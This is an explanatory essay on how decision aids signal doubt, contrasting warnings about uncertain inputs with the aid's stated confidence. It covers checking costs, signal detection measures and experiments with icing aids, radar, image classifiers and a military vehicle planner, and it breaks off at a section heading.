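# Warnings about a decision aid's inputs and statements of its own confidence

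## What the two statements say and what each leaves to check

A decision aid is a system that recommends an action or a judgement to a person, called the operator, who may accept or reject it. For example, a car's satellite navigation proposes a route that the driver can follow or ignore. Other aids advise pilots about ice building up on the aircraft, help a military planner choose among vehicles, grade photographs of the retina for signs of disease, or answer questions from a collection of documents. All of them are sometimes wrong, so the operator needs some sign of when to look more closely.

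Designers commonly show doubt in two ways. An input warning, which researchers call environmental uncertainty information, tells the user that an input's effect is uncertain. For example, the display reads "it is uncertain how fog will affect this vehicle's speed" and gives no figure for how likely the advice is to be right. A confidence statement, or automation confidence information, gives the aid's own estimate of how likely its final advice is to be right in each case, such as "60% confident". *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) explicitly distinguishes the two. It is easy to mistake one for a rougher version of the other because both express doubt and can appear beside the same recommendation.

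### From the inputs to the operator's choice

Suppose an operator has to send one of two ground vehicles, A or B, to a search area, and wants the one that will arrive first. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that people can hand over to automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The aid in this example performs the first two and proposes a decision for the third. It collects inputs such as the length of each road, the speed each vehicle can maintain and the weather along the way. It uses these to calculate each vehicle's travel time, and recommends the vehicle with the shorter time. The operator accepts or rejects the recommendation and sends a vehicle.

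An input warning comes near the start of this chain, before anyone has compared A with B. It concerns one item the aid collects, or the way that item enters the calculation. A confidence statement comes at the end, after the comparison, when the aid has combined every doubt it has recorded into a single figure. *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2018), a survey of the signals that systems give to adjust their users' trust, makes a related distinction between signals that come from one capability of a system and signals that draw on several. In the vehicle case, the warning shows where a doubt lies but not how it affects the advice. The confidence figure shows the combined effect of the recorded doubts without identifying their sources.

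Overall reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid's advice is right, not the chance that a particular recommendation is right. An aid with an overall reliability of 80% might report 95% confidence on half its cases and 65% on the other half. If its advice turns out right in 95% of the first group and 65% of the second, the aid is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. An operator who has only the overall figure has no reason to treat one recommendation differently from another. People also learn that figure from experience, and it influences them alongside the displayed confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence influenced whether people believed the answers were correct, but the accuracy they had observed had the stronger effect on whether they accepted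 them.

In this field, transparency means displaying the aid's goal, its reasoning and the outcome it predicts if the operator follows its advice. For the two vehicles, the display might be a table of each one's travel time, the minutes added for each obstacle and the resulting arrival time. Such a table can carry an input warning, a confidence statement, both or neither. Operators can use it for scrutiny, which means checking the aid's inputs and reasoning before accepting or rejecting its advice. On its own, the table gives them no reason to scrutinise one case more than another.

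In US intelligence work, "confidence" has a different meaning. Under ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, confidence concerns the evidence and logic behind a judgement, while likelihood is rated on a separate scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Under the directive, an aid's "60% confident" would count as a likelihood.

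### Two vehicles in fog

Suppose vehicle A needs 20 minutes to reach the search area without fog, and B needs 26. Fog on A's road will add 0 to 10 minutes, with every value in that range equally likely. B's road has no fog. A arrives first if the fog delays it by less than 6 minutes, which has a probability of 60%. An aid that accounts for all of this recommends A and reports 60% confidence.

If B had a longer road and needed 32 minutes, A would be faster whatever the fog does, because A takes at most 30. The aid could then report certainty that A is faster. But the fog would be as uncertain as before, so the aid should still display the same input warning.

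The cases differ in the margin by which the recommended option leads the next best. This margin determines how large an input error must be to reverse the advice. Before any allowance for fog, A leads by 6 minutes in the first case and by 12 in the second, so a delay of at most 10 minutes can change the recommendation only in the first. The table varies B's time while the fog, and the warning about it, stay the same.

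| Time B needs | A's lead before fog | Chance that A is faster | Advice and confidence with fog in the calculation | Advice and confidence with fog left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 min | 2 min | 20% | B, 80% | A, near certain |
| 26 min | 6 min | 60% | A, 60% | A, near certain |
| 29 min | 9 min | 90% | A, 90% | A, near certain |
| 32 min | 12 min | 100% | A, 100% | A, near certain |

The same input warning can appear with many different confidence levels, and in the first row it appears with the opposite advice. An operator who reads "fog: effect on speed uncertain" and infers that the recommendation is shaky will be right about the second row but wrong about the fourth.

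Conversely, the same confidence level can have different causes. Suppose there is no fog, so A takes exactly 20 minutes, but nobody has recorded B's load, so B's time is equally likely to be anywhere from 16 to 26 minutes. A beats B if B takes more than 20 minutes, and the chance of that is again 60%. The display is the same as it was in fog, but the operator now needs to ask about the load, and a call for a weather report would be wasted. Other aids can show 60% without any single doubtful input. For example, a statistical model fitted to past missions might show it because the favoured vehicle won in six out of ten similar missions.

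The last column of the table is the most worrying. It shows an aid that has no fog data and assumes A takes 20 minutes in every row. The aid reports near certainty throughout, but it recommends the faster vehicle on every mission only when B takes 32 minutes. That falls to 60% of missions when B takes 26 minutes and 20% when B takes 22. The aid's confidence covers only the factors it represents, so no later calculation on the confidence figure alone can account for the fog.

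Checking an aid's calibration may not reveal that it lacks a relevant input. Suppose there is fog on A's road one day in ten, and consider missions where the aid estimates that A is 6 minutes faster. A is in fact faster on all the clear days and on 60% of the foggy ones, which makes 96% overall. An aid without fog data could display 96% on every one of these missions, and that figure would match its records. It is a sound average over clear and foggy days, which the aid cannot tell apart. But the correct figure is 60% for an operator who can see fog through the window, and 100% for one who can see that the road is clear.

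Input warnings share part of this weakness, because an aid with no fog data will not generate a warning about today's fog either. But they have a workaround that confidence statements lack, because the aid's builders usually know which conditions they left out and can print a standing notice ("travel times take no account of visibility") without any sensor or model. A transparent display can serve the same purpose if the operator reads it closely. The table of travel times has no line for fog, and someone who has just driven through fog may notice the omission.

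To get from an input warning to the chance that the advice is right, the operator needs three more pieces of information. These are the margin, which a transparent display may show, the range of the possible error, which the word "uncertain" does not give, and how the likely values are spread within that range. Rough guesses about the spread can be badly wrong, and the warning would be worded the same for each of the following spreads. With B at 26 minutes and a delay to A of 0 to 10 minutes, A has a 60% chance of being faster if all delays are equally likely. The chance is 84% if short delays are more likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 10 minutes. If long delays are more likely, in the mirror image of that line, the chance is 36% and B is the better choice.

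### When checking pays

Checking takes time and attention, so the sensible question is whether it is worth it in the case at hand. Let p be the chance that the advice is right and L the loss from acting on wrong advice. Accepting without a check then costs (1 − p) × L on average. Suppose that a check costs C and catches an error, if there is one, with probability d. The operator who checks pays C for certain and still suffers the loss when an error slips through, which comes to C + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper course when

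(1 − p) × d × L > C.

If d = 0.7, L = 100 and C = 10, the left side at p = 0.6 is 0.4 × 0.7 × 100 = 28. This is more than C, so checking is worthwhile. At p = 0.9 the left side falls to 7, which is less than C, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The two sides are equal at p = 1 − C/(d × L), or about 0.86.

A confidence statement gives p directly, which is its great advantage, and it also lets reviewers rank cases. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on what firms in regulated industries have to inspect before they can use an AI tool, notes that reviewers start with the outputs of lowest stated confidence, and that they have nothing to sort by if the tool states none. An operator who has only input warnings gets twenty identical ones for twenty missions in the same fog, and must work through the margins to find the three that matter.

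The figure need not be very exact. Under Chow's classic 1970 rule, an automatic classifier answers only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 minus the cost of declining to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it matters only which side of the threshold the probability falls on. With a cost of 0.2, the classifier answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, our operator only needs to know whether p is above or below 86%. A display that shows one of two words could indicate this, provided it switches words at 86%. But the threshold depends on L and C. Choosing the wrong vehicle may waste four minutes on a routine patrol but lead to a death in a rescue, and whoever chose the display's words seldom knew which task it would be used for.

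An input warning shows the operator where to look, which raises d or lowers C, but it leaves the operator to estimate p. Suppose the aid reports 60%, the trouble is equally likely to lie in any of five inputs, and the operator has time to examine only one. A check that would find the error 70% of the time in the right place now finds it 14% of the time. The left side of the rule drops from 28 to 5.6, which is below the C of 10. Examining all five inputs restores the 28 but raises C to 50. So a confidence of 60% doesn't justify a check until something directs the operator to the fog. The plainest reason neither statement can replace the other is that they fill in different terms of the same inequality.

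The rule assumes that checking never leads the operator to reject correct advice, but in practice people do talk themselves out of good recommendations. If a check makes the operator reject correct advice with probability f, and that mistake also results in a loss of L, the left side falls by p × f × L. At p = 0.6 and f = 0.1, it falls from 28 to 22, and checking is still worthwhile. At p = 0.9 and the same f, it falls from 7 to −2, so checking does harm even if it takes no time or effort. Rechecking highly confident advice from a well-calibrated aid out of nervousness is therefore a mistake, unless the operator has grounds for thinking that the aid has left something out.

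It also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss. That is reasonable with two vehicles, because an operator who rejects A has B. In other tasks, the operator has to produce the right answer alone. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for workers who may delegate a task to an AI system and then verify the result. It replaces L with the stake multiplied by the worker's own chance of success, minus the cost of redoing the task. In the paper's plotted example, the worker has 14 units at stake and succeeds unaided 75% of the time. If redoing the task costs 2.5 units, a value in the middle of the paper's range, catching an error is worth 8 units. An operator who could not do better than the aid therefore has less to gain from finding its mistakes.

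In a real case d is a matter of choice, too, since a longer check finds more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the worked example κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error that the checker finds takes 10 and an error that gets through costs 600. Checking then stops paying once the error rate falls below 0.85%. Above that, the best length of check grows with the logarithm of the error rate, which by the formula makes about 12 minutes for advice that is 90% likely to be right and 19 for advice at 60%. High stakes keep both well above zero, and the confidence figure moves the effort by a third or so. (The exact logarithm depends on the assumed form of the search, as Lijo shows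 by trying others.)

The same model estimates the time lost by using a wrong p. Someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the errors they miss. Someone who believes errors are ten times more common than they are loses about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the first mistake on an AI reviewer checking figures in short financial briefs. When given an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is not direct evidence about people. But the reviewer was in the same position as an operator whose aid has no record of the fog, and the result suggests that checking too much is the safer error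 when a confidence figure may be off.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that if the operator can also reject advice without checking it, the best policy has two thresholds. The operator accepts the advice when its chance of being right is above the upper threshold, rejects it when the chance is below the lower one, and checks in between. If a check always settles the matter, and the penalty is 10 for checking and 100 for either wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the advice, the thresholds are 90% and 10%. With two vehicles, the lower threshold is never reached, because an aid that gave A a chance below 50% would recommend B. It matters for aids that choose among many options, where even the best option may be unlikely to be right.

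### Measuring how well operators accept and reject

An operator can make two kinds of error: rejecting right advice, which researchers call disuse, and accepting wrong advice, which they call misuse. Experimenters therefore measure both the hit rate, which is the share of right advice the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice the operator rejects. Neither rate is enough on its own to score an operator, since anyone can get a perfect hit rate by accepting everything.

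Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into a pair of measures that keep skill and inclination apart. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, measures how far the operator leans towards agreeing whatever the quality of the advice; negative values mean a lean towards accepting, positive values a lean towards rejecting, and zero no lean. The standard formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out with methods for computing them, are

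d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice accepted, which is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.282 and z(0.3) is −0.524. The measure d′ is unrelated to the d in the checking rule. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers adjust them slightly. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment on advice of this kind, replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases.

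The table shows four invented operators using the aid described earlier, which is right in 80% of cases and reports 95% confidence on half of all cases and 65% on the rest.

| Operator | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards accepting | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86% |
| Leans towards rejecting | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.81 | +0.38 | 74% |
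| Accepts at 95%, rejects at 65% | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.39 | +0.46 | 65% |
| Accepts at 95%, checks at 65% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 3.02 | −1.22 | 92% |

The first two operators are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and differ only in whether they lean towards accepting or rejecting it. Because the aid is mostly right, the operator who leans towards accepting makes more correct decisions. If the aid were right half the time, both would decide correctly in 80% of cases, and accuracy alone would not show that they make opposite mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for using signal detection measures in studies of AI advice for this reason.

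Real figures can be much worse than the invented ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, news headlines, hotel reviews and similar items with an AI system's advice. When the system contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own view in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means little ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.6, which means a marked tendency to reject advice whether good or bad. That tendency reduced accuracy, because in these disagreements the system was right more often than the person (21% of all cases against 13%).

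The third operator in the table accepts advice when the confidence figure is high and rejects it when the figure is low, which a confidence display seems to encourage. This produces a respectable d′ without the operator examining any inputs, because the figure carries information. But it produces fewer right decisions than accepting everything, which would score 80%, because advice at 65% is still more likely to be right than wrong. The fourth operator checks the advice when the figure is low, following the rule at these costs (0.35 × 0.7 × 100 = 24.5, against 10), and catches 70% of the errors among those cases without rejecting any right advice. Catching that 70% depends on the operator knowing which input to examine, which a display of "65%" does not indicate.

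## The in-flight icing aid and later tests of stated confidence

There is a strong case for a confidence statement in an aid for in-flight icing, because the pilot can see little of the problem and has to act quickly. Ice can stall either the wing or the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, and the remedy for each stall makes the other worse. When the wing stalls, air no longer flows smoothly over it and it loses lift, so the pilot needs to lower the nose and add power. The tailplane normally holds the nose up by pushing downwards. When it stalls, the nose drops, and the usual remedy is to pull back on the controls and raise the flaps.

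### What the pilot cannot see

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a project to build an in-flight icing aid. They sent 6,407 questionnaires to nine regional airlines and analysed replies from 386 pilots, 93% of whom said they detect and diagnose ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, particularly at night, and they do not look for ice unless they already suspect it. The autopilot can also hide the effects of ice by correcting for them. When an American Eagle aircraft rolled out of control near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder was logging 96 quantities, but none of that information reached the crew in time to help them.

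Ice of the same thickness can do very different amounts of harm depending on its shape and position, so measuring thickness is not enough. The project therefore drew on measurements from the whole aircraft. A neural network, a program that learns from examples how to turn many measurements into an estimate, used the aircraft's speed, its angle to the airflow, its response to the controls and the forces on the hinges of its control surfaces to estimate how badly ice was affecting it. The researchers also wanted the system to distinguish tail trouble, which shows up in the aircraft's pitching, from wing trouble that makes it roll.

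In simulation, the network's error exceeded 1% of the difference between a clean aircraft and a typically iced one at only 0.31% of the moments sampled. However, the researchers tested the network on the same 230 simulated flights that supplied its training examples. Bragg and colleagues also warned that most of the accuracy came from the simulated hinge forces, which real sensors might not match. Without those forces, the estimates were clearly worse, although errors above 10% were still rare.

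An input warning for this aid could report that turbulence was disturbing the measurements. In test flights, some estimates of how the aircraft responded to its controls shifted more than ice should have caused, and the researchers suspected turbulence. The simulations also showed that a broad downdraught can slow an aircraft much as ice does. If the training examples included no such downdraughts, the network could classify one as ice with high confidence. The pilot would need a standing notice that the confidence figure did not account for downdraughts.

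The project's human factors researchers considered two ways of presenting the result. A status display describes the icing and leaves the response to the pilot. A command display recommends the response, which saves a step when time is short. In a simulator experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each, nine with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with neither. Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with a display did worse than those without one. This gap was particularly large with the command display, and with kinds of icing the pilots did not know.

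If an aid makes mistakes, a status display such as "ice on the tail" is safer than an instruction to pull back, because the pilot can compare the diagnosis with how the aircraft feels before acting. To check an instruction, the pilot must first work out the diagnosis behind it, which is harder when the icing is unfamiliar. However, a status display doesn't warn the pilot when a particular diagnosis is wrong.

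### Showing the aid's current confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would do better if an icing aid displayed its confidence. They had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion simulator. They told 15 of the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other 15 a graph of its confidence, which changed from one icing encounter to the next.

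Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, a dissertation on confidence displays, reports that the aid's overall reliability was 70%. The graph showed the aid's confidence in the current case and the previous four, so pilots could see whether confidence was steady or changing.

Pilots with the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. They estimated the aid's accuracy more closely, even though the experimenters had given the other group the overall figure. According to Price, pilots who had only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task and were more likely to follow wrong advice, especially when they were busy.

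The reversals help to explain how the display could prevent stalls. During an approach, a pilot has no time to examine the network's inputs and no way to inspect the tail. But the pilot can test a remedy by trying it, because only a correct one improves the aircraft's behaviour. In the terms of the checking rule, this check takes little effort and catches many errors, provided that the pilot watches for the result and is ready to switch remedies. Low confidence is a reason to treat the first remedy as a trial. An input warning about turbulence would have been harder to use at that moment, because the pilot would still have had to work out whether turbulence could have changed the network's diagnosis from "wing" to "tail".

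Both groups in the experiment received information about how reliable the advice was, one as an overall figure and the other case by case, but neither received an input warning. The results therefore favour current confidence over overall reliability, but they give no evidence about whether current confidence is better or worse than a warning about a doubtful measurement, or whether pilots would benefit from having both.

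The experiment also tested confidence statements under favourable conditions. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter defined system confidence as "an accurate system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". An aid in service must be shown to meet that definition, and the downdraughts illustrate how it might fail to.

Even under those conditions, pilots did not always use the display well. Tatasciore and colleagues note that many pilots reported that they simply disagreed with all low-confidence advice, which led to errors whenever that advice was correct.

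Whether that habit helps or harms depends on how often low-confidence advice is right. Suppose the only choice is between the wing remedy and the tail remedy. If low-confidence advice is right one time in four, a pilot who always does the opposite will be right three times in four. If it is right 60% of the time, the same habit raises the pilot's error rate from 40% to 60%. The pilot can't tell from the word "low" which situation applies. Following the advice provisionally while watching the aircraft is a better response to low confidence than automatic rejection, because it avoids much of the harm in either case.

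It is also unclear how much attention the graph took. The pilots had to monitor a panel for an equipment failure that occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph added no burden. Price rightly objects that a task everyone fails cannot show a difference between the groups. The graph might have taken much of the pilots' attention without lowering a score that was already zero.

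### Graded warnings and numerical ratings

Graded alarms are a simpler form of the same idea. A binary alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high", and a graded alarm adds a state between them, "potentially too high", which indicates a less certain alert. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms led to better results than binary ones, presumably because people could better estimate how likely each alert was to be real.

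A made-up example shows where the advantage could come from. Suppose a binary alarm goes off 100 times, 40 of the alerts are real, and the operator has time to investigate 50. An operator who chooses at random will find about 20 of the real ones. Now suppose a graded alarm labels 30 of the same alerts "too high", and 27 of these are real. The operator can act on all 30 without investigating them and use the 50 investigations on the other 70 alerts, which contain 13 real ones. That deals with about 36 of the 40 real alerts, though three of the actions would be needless. An operator with time to investigate all 100 would find all 40 with either alarm, so the grading would save effort without improving the result.

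Bartlett and McCarley found no such advantage in experiments from 2017 and 2019, which Tatasciore and colleagues also describe. People judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, with help from an aid. In the first study, the aid gave a numerical rating of how strong its evidence was. In the second, it gave either a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1. (If each colour is the right answer equally often, 39:1 means a 97.5% chance of being right.) None of these formats helped people use the aid better.

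Even people who handle numbers well may have had little to gain from them. Suppose a person working alone is right 77% of the time, the aid is right 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. On the standard signal detection model, these accuracies correspond to d′ values of 1.5 and 2. If the aid gave the exact strength of its evidence, a person who combined the two sources perfectly would reach a d′ of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 and be right 89% of the time. If the aid named only a colour, that person would be right at most 87% of the time.

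Plain advice therefore gives a perfect user ten of the twelve percentage points available, and the added rating gives only the other two. Real users make less than perfect use of both, so an experiment would need a great many trials to detect the rating's remaining benefit. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, but they show why a null result in this kind of task is weak evidence against confidence statements elsewhere.

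Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), found that people adjust their behaviour to a stated figure. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. An aid then displayed its confidence that there was a target as 25%, 50% or 75%. The figures were correct, since targets appeared in exactly the stated share of images at each level. The table gives the results for the clearer images. The third column of percentages is calculated from the average numbers of reports and false alarms in the paper.

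| Stated confidence that a target is present | Images in which students reported a target | False alarms among images without a target | Right decisions by students | Right decisions by always choosing the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 70% | 75% |

Spain and Bliss counted the extra false alarms at 75% as a drawback of showing confidence, and compared them to automation bias, the habit of letting an aid's advice replace one's own thinking. The last two columns suggest a different reading. When 18 out of 24 images contain a target, it makes sense to lean heavily towards reporting one, even though this produces some false alarms. At both 25% and 75%, the students would have done slightly better by ignoring the image and always giving the likelier answer. Instead, they reported targets at nearly the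 same rate as the stated confidence. For poorer images, in which they could see very little, the same calculation gives only about 64% correct decisions at a stated confidence of 75%, and 53% at 25%.

The students also gave more weight to the same confidence figure when the experimenters had described the aid as an expert system rather than a novice one, although the aids were otherwise identical. With the poorer images and 75% confidence, they reported a target in about 20 of 24 images with the "expert" aid and 18 with the "novice" one. A designer therefore cannot assume that every user will give even an accurate confidence figure the same weight.

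### Confidence spread over several options

The dots and radar images had two possible answers. Many aids choose among more than two, and can show their confidence in each. The user can then see which option comes second and how close it is, which a single percentage doesn't show.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), had 135 online participants sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person classified 192 images, first alone and then with advice from an image classifier. One group saw only the classifier's first choice. The other saw all 16 categories, shaded from white to dark green as confidence increased. Within each group, people worked with one of three classifiers, whose accuracy was well below, about equal to or above the human average.

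The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. The changes in accuracy are smaller than these figures, because odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time, the shading would change accuracy to about 82% with the best classifier and 75% with the worst. The effects are also less certain than the published intervals suggest, because the regression, as described, adjusts for how distorted each image was but not for differences between people, and each combination of classifier and display had only 20 to 24 participants.

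The shading raised the odds that people would give up their first answer by 56% with the weakest classifier and by 41% with the middle one, but lowered them by 30% with the best. The increase with the weakest classifier was unhelpful. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that calibration was the reason. The weakest classifier's stated confidence was also furthest from its actual accuracy, so people could have accepted wrong answers because they were shaded dark green. With the best classifier, confident participants could have used pale shading to judge when to keep their own answer.

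This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues point out that little research has directly compared well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores. People who saw the shading also learned the classifier's second and third choices as well as its confidence, and a list of alternatives could prompt someone to switch even if the shades carried no information.

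A more recent experiment shows how much the format of stated confidence can matter when two options are close. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to play customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten e-mails, an AI system ranked eight prepared replies. Fifty-three participants saw the system's confidence in each reply as a decimal number, and 51 saw it as a green, yellow or red traffic light. The experimenters told everyone that the first-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. For two of the e-mails, the first-ranked reply was wrong and the second-ranked reply was right.

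Numbers helped more with one of these two e-mails, and lights helped more with the other. For one, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24, shown as a yellow light and a red light. Of those who saw numbers, 96% chose the right reply, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. For the other e-mail, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both replies received a yellow light. Of those who saw lights, 88% chose correctly, compared with 66% of those who saw numbers.

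Markus and colleagues attribute this to how each format showed the gap between the first and second replies. The red light made the correct reply look ruled out, while 0.24 left it as a possibility. In the other case, the two yellow lights made the replies look equal, so people had to read both, while the decimals always showed one ahead. The cruder display conveyed the margin better there because it hid a lead too small to rely on. The traffic lights' advantage did not come from being easier to understand, since the two groups reported similar workloads.

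The evidence comes from only two e-mails, which also differed in difficulty. The groups differed on a third e-mail too, where the system's first choice was right, and the researchers had no explanation for that difference. Over all ten e-mails, participants chose correctly 91% of the time with lights and 92% with numbers. Everyone saw confidence in some form, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than a plain ranking.

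### Two null results

Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested confidence estimates in a simplified task of avoiding collisions at sea. In their second experiment, an aid recommended a course of action and displayed its confidence, but the estimates brought no benefit. People followed the aid less on harder problems, where it was less reliable and they trusted it less. The researchers had expected people to follow it more, because harder problems should give people more reason to want help. Either response could be reasonable, since a drop in the aid's accuracy justifies following it less only if the person's own accuracy has dropped less.

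In the first experiment in the same paper, the instructions told people beforehand which features of the situation the aid took into account, and they followed its advice more and performed better. That information concerns the aid's inputs, like a standing notice of what a route planner leaves out, although it expresses no doubt about them. Information about inputs and confidence figures were tested in separate experiments, which limits the comparison. But it suggests that people can benefit from knowing what an aid considers, even in a task where a confidence figure does not help them.

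Price obtained the other null result with a consumer aid that recommended one of 15 prescription drug plans listed in a table. Its confidence displays included numbers and computer-drawn faces whose expressions indicated high or low confidence, which were meant to be easy to read. None of the displays improved trust or performance compared with no display.

To explain when extra information helps, Price uses an older distinction between two kinds of difficult task. In some tasks people lack data, as when an image is too blurred to read, and more information can help them. In others they already have more data than they can process, and another figure only adds to it. Comparing 15 insurance plans feature by feature is a task of the second kind. In some conditions, Price also set stated confidence independently of actual reliability, to see which of the two people would follow. Someone who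 notices that the confidence figure does not predict errors has good reason to stop looking at it.

### What separates the successes from the null results

The experiments are hard to compare because they measured confidence statements against different things.

| Experiment | What the confidence display was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Overall reliability only | Fewer stalls, more reversals of a failed response |
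| Wiczorek and Manzey | An alarm with two levels | Better results with the graded alarm |
| Bartlett and McCarley | Advice without graded certainty | No improvement |
| Spain and Bliss | Other confidence levels, or no aid at all | People followed the figure, with more false alarms when it was high |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | The classifier's first choice only | Better with the best classifier, worse with the worst |
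| Markus and colleagues | Another way of showing confidence | Each format better on one of the two wrong recommendations |
| Pharmer and colleagues | Advice without confidence estimates | No benefit |
| Price | Advice without a confidence display | No difference |

The most convincing explanation for the icing result is that the pilots could respond usefully to low confidence by applying one remedy, watching the aircraft and switching to the other remedy if the first failed. A person judging dots, who has already seen the image and the advice, can only lean more towards one answer or the other, which helps only when the confidence figure is low enough to change the best choice. The support staff were in a position more like the pilots', because they could read the second reply and compare it with the e-mail. When the top two scores were close, more of them chose correctly if the display showed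 the two replies as level.

The pilots also had little evidence of their own. They could not see the tail and had few other cues, so the aid's stated doubts gave them new information. People looking at dots or photographs already have an impression of how hard each image is to judge, and the aid's stated confidence often repeats it, so even an accurate statement adds less. But having little evidence does not ensure that people use the aid's figures well. The students with the poorest radar images had the most to gain from the figures, yet they did much worse than they would have by relying on the figures alone.

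Experience may also be part of the answer. The icing experiment used instructor pilots, who knew what a failed recovery looks like, whereas most participants in the other experiments were students or online workers new to the task. None of these experiments gave the same task to both experts and novices, so the effect of expertise is only a guess.

A second task that competes for attention could either increase or reduce the benefit of a confidence statement. A good statement becomes more valuable because someone who cannot check everything needs to know where checking matters most, as in the example of the 100 alerts. The icing experiment offers some support for this, since the pilots who knew only the overall reliability followed wrong advice most often under high workload. In the image classification and customer support tasks, people handled one item at a time and had no other duties.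 They could examine every case whatever the display showed, so a figure that saved them effort would not have improved their accuracy.

But reading the display also takes attention, which busy people may not have to spare. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants supervised a drone that looked for potholes, and they could take over the inspection themselves. When bad weather arrived, which was easy to see and hear, an on-screen indicator correctly showed that the automatic inspection had become much less reliable. People who had only the indicator took too little notice of it and kept relying on the drone, even though they would have done better by hand. Groups that also received a prompt when they appeared to be trusting the drone too much had higher d′ values in the bad weather, and the gain was statistically significant for a prompt in words. Their overall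 accuracy was not significantly better.

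## The military multi-vehicle planner: showing what is uncertain in the environment

The experiments on icing, radar images and customer e-mails tested stated confidence but not input warnings. The main evidence on input warnings comes from a US military research project, IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, where "UxV" means any uncrewed vehicle). Its planner proposes how a team of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles should respond to a threat to a base. Researchers compared several displays for the planner, some of which warned that a condition such as fog had an uncertain effect.

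### The planning task

Barnes, Chen and Hill describe the full system in *Humans and Autonomy* (2017). An operator defending a coastal base has to respond to suspicious events, such as someone approaching the shore. A coordinator first suggests a "play", a template for a type of mission. The planner then selects vehicles and sensors for the play and works out their routes. The operator can accept the plan, adjust it or choose a different one.

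The experiments used a simpler version, with college students as operators and a simulated planner. For each mission, the planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. The student had to choose between the two plans by weighing factors such as the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each.

According to Bhaskara's 2017 review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, the students also received four messages before each mission, two of which were relevant to the choice. The messages contained patrol reports, news about the vehicles or information from the commander. They could make B the right plan even though the planner recommended A, so the students sometimes knew something the planner had not taken into account.

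### Where the transparency model puts uncertainty

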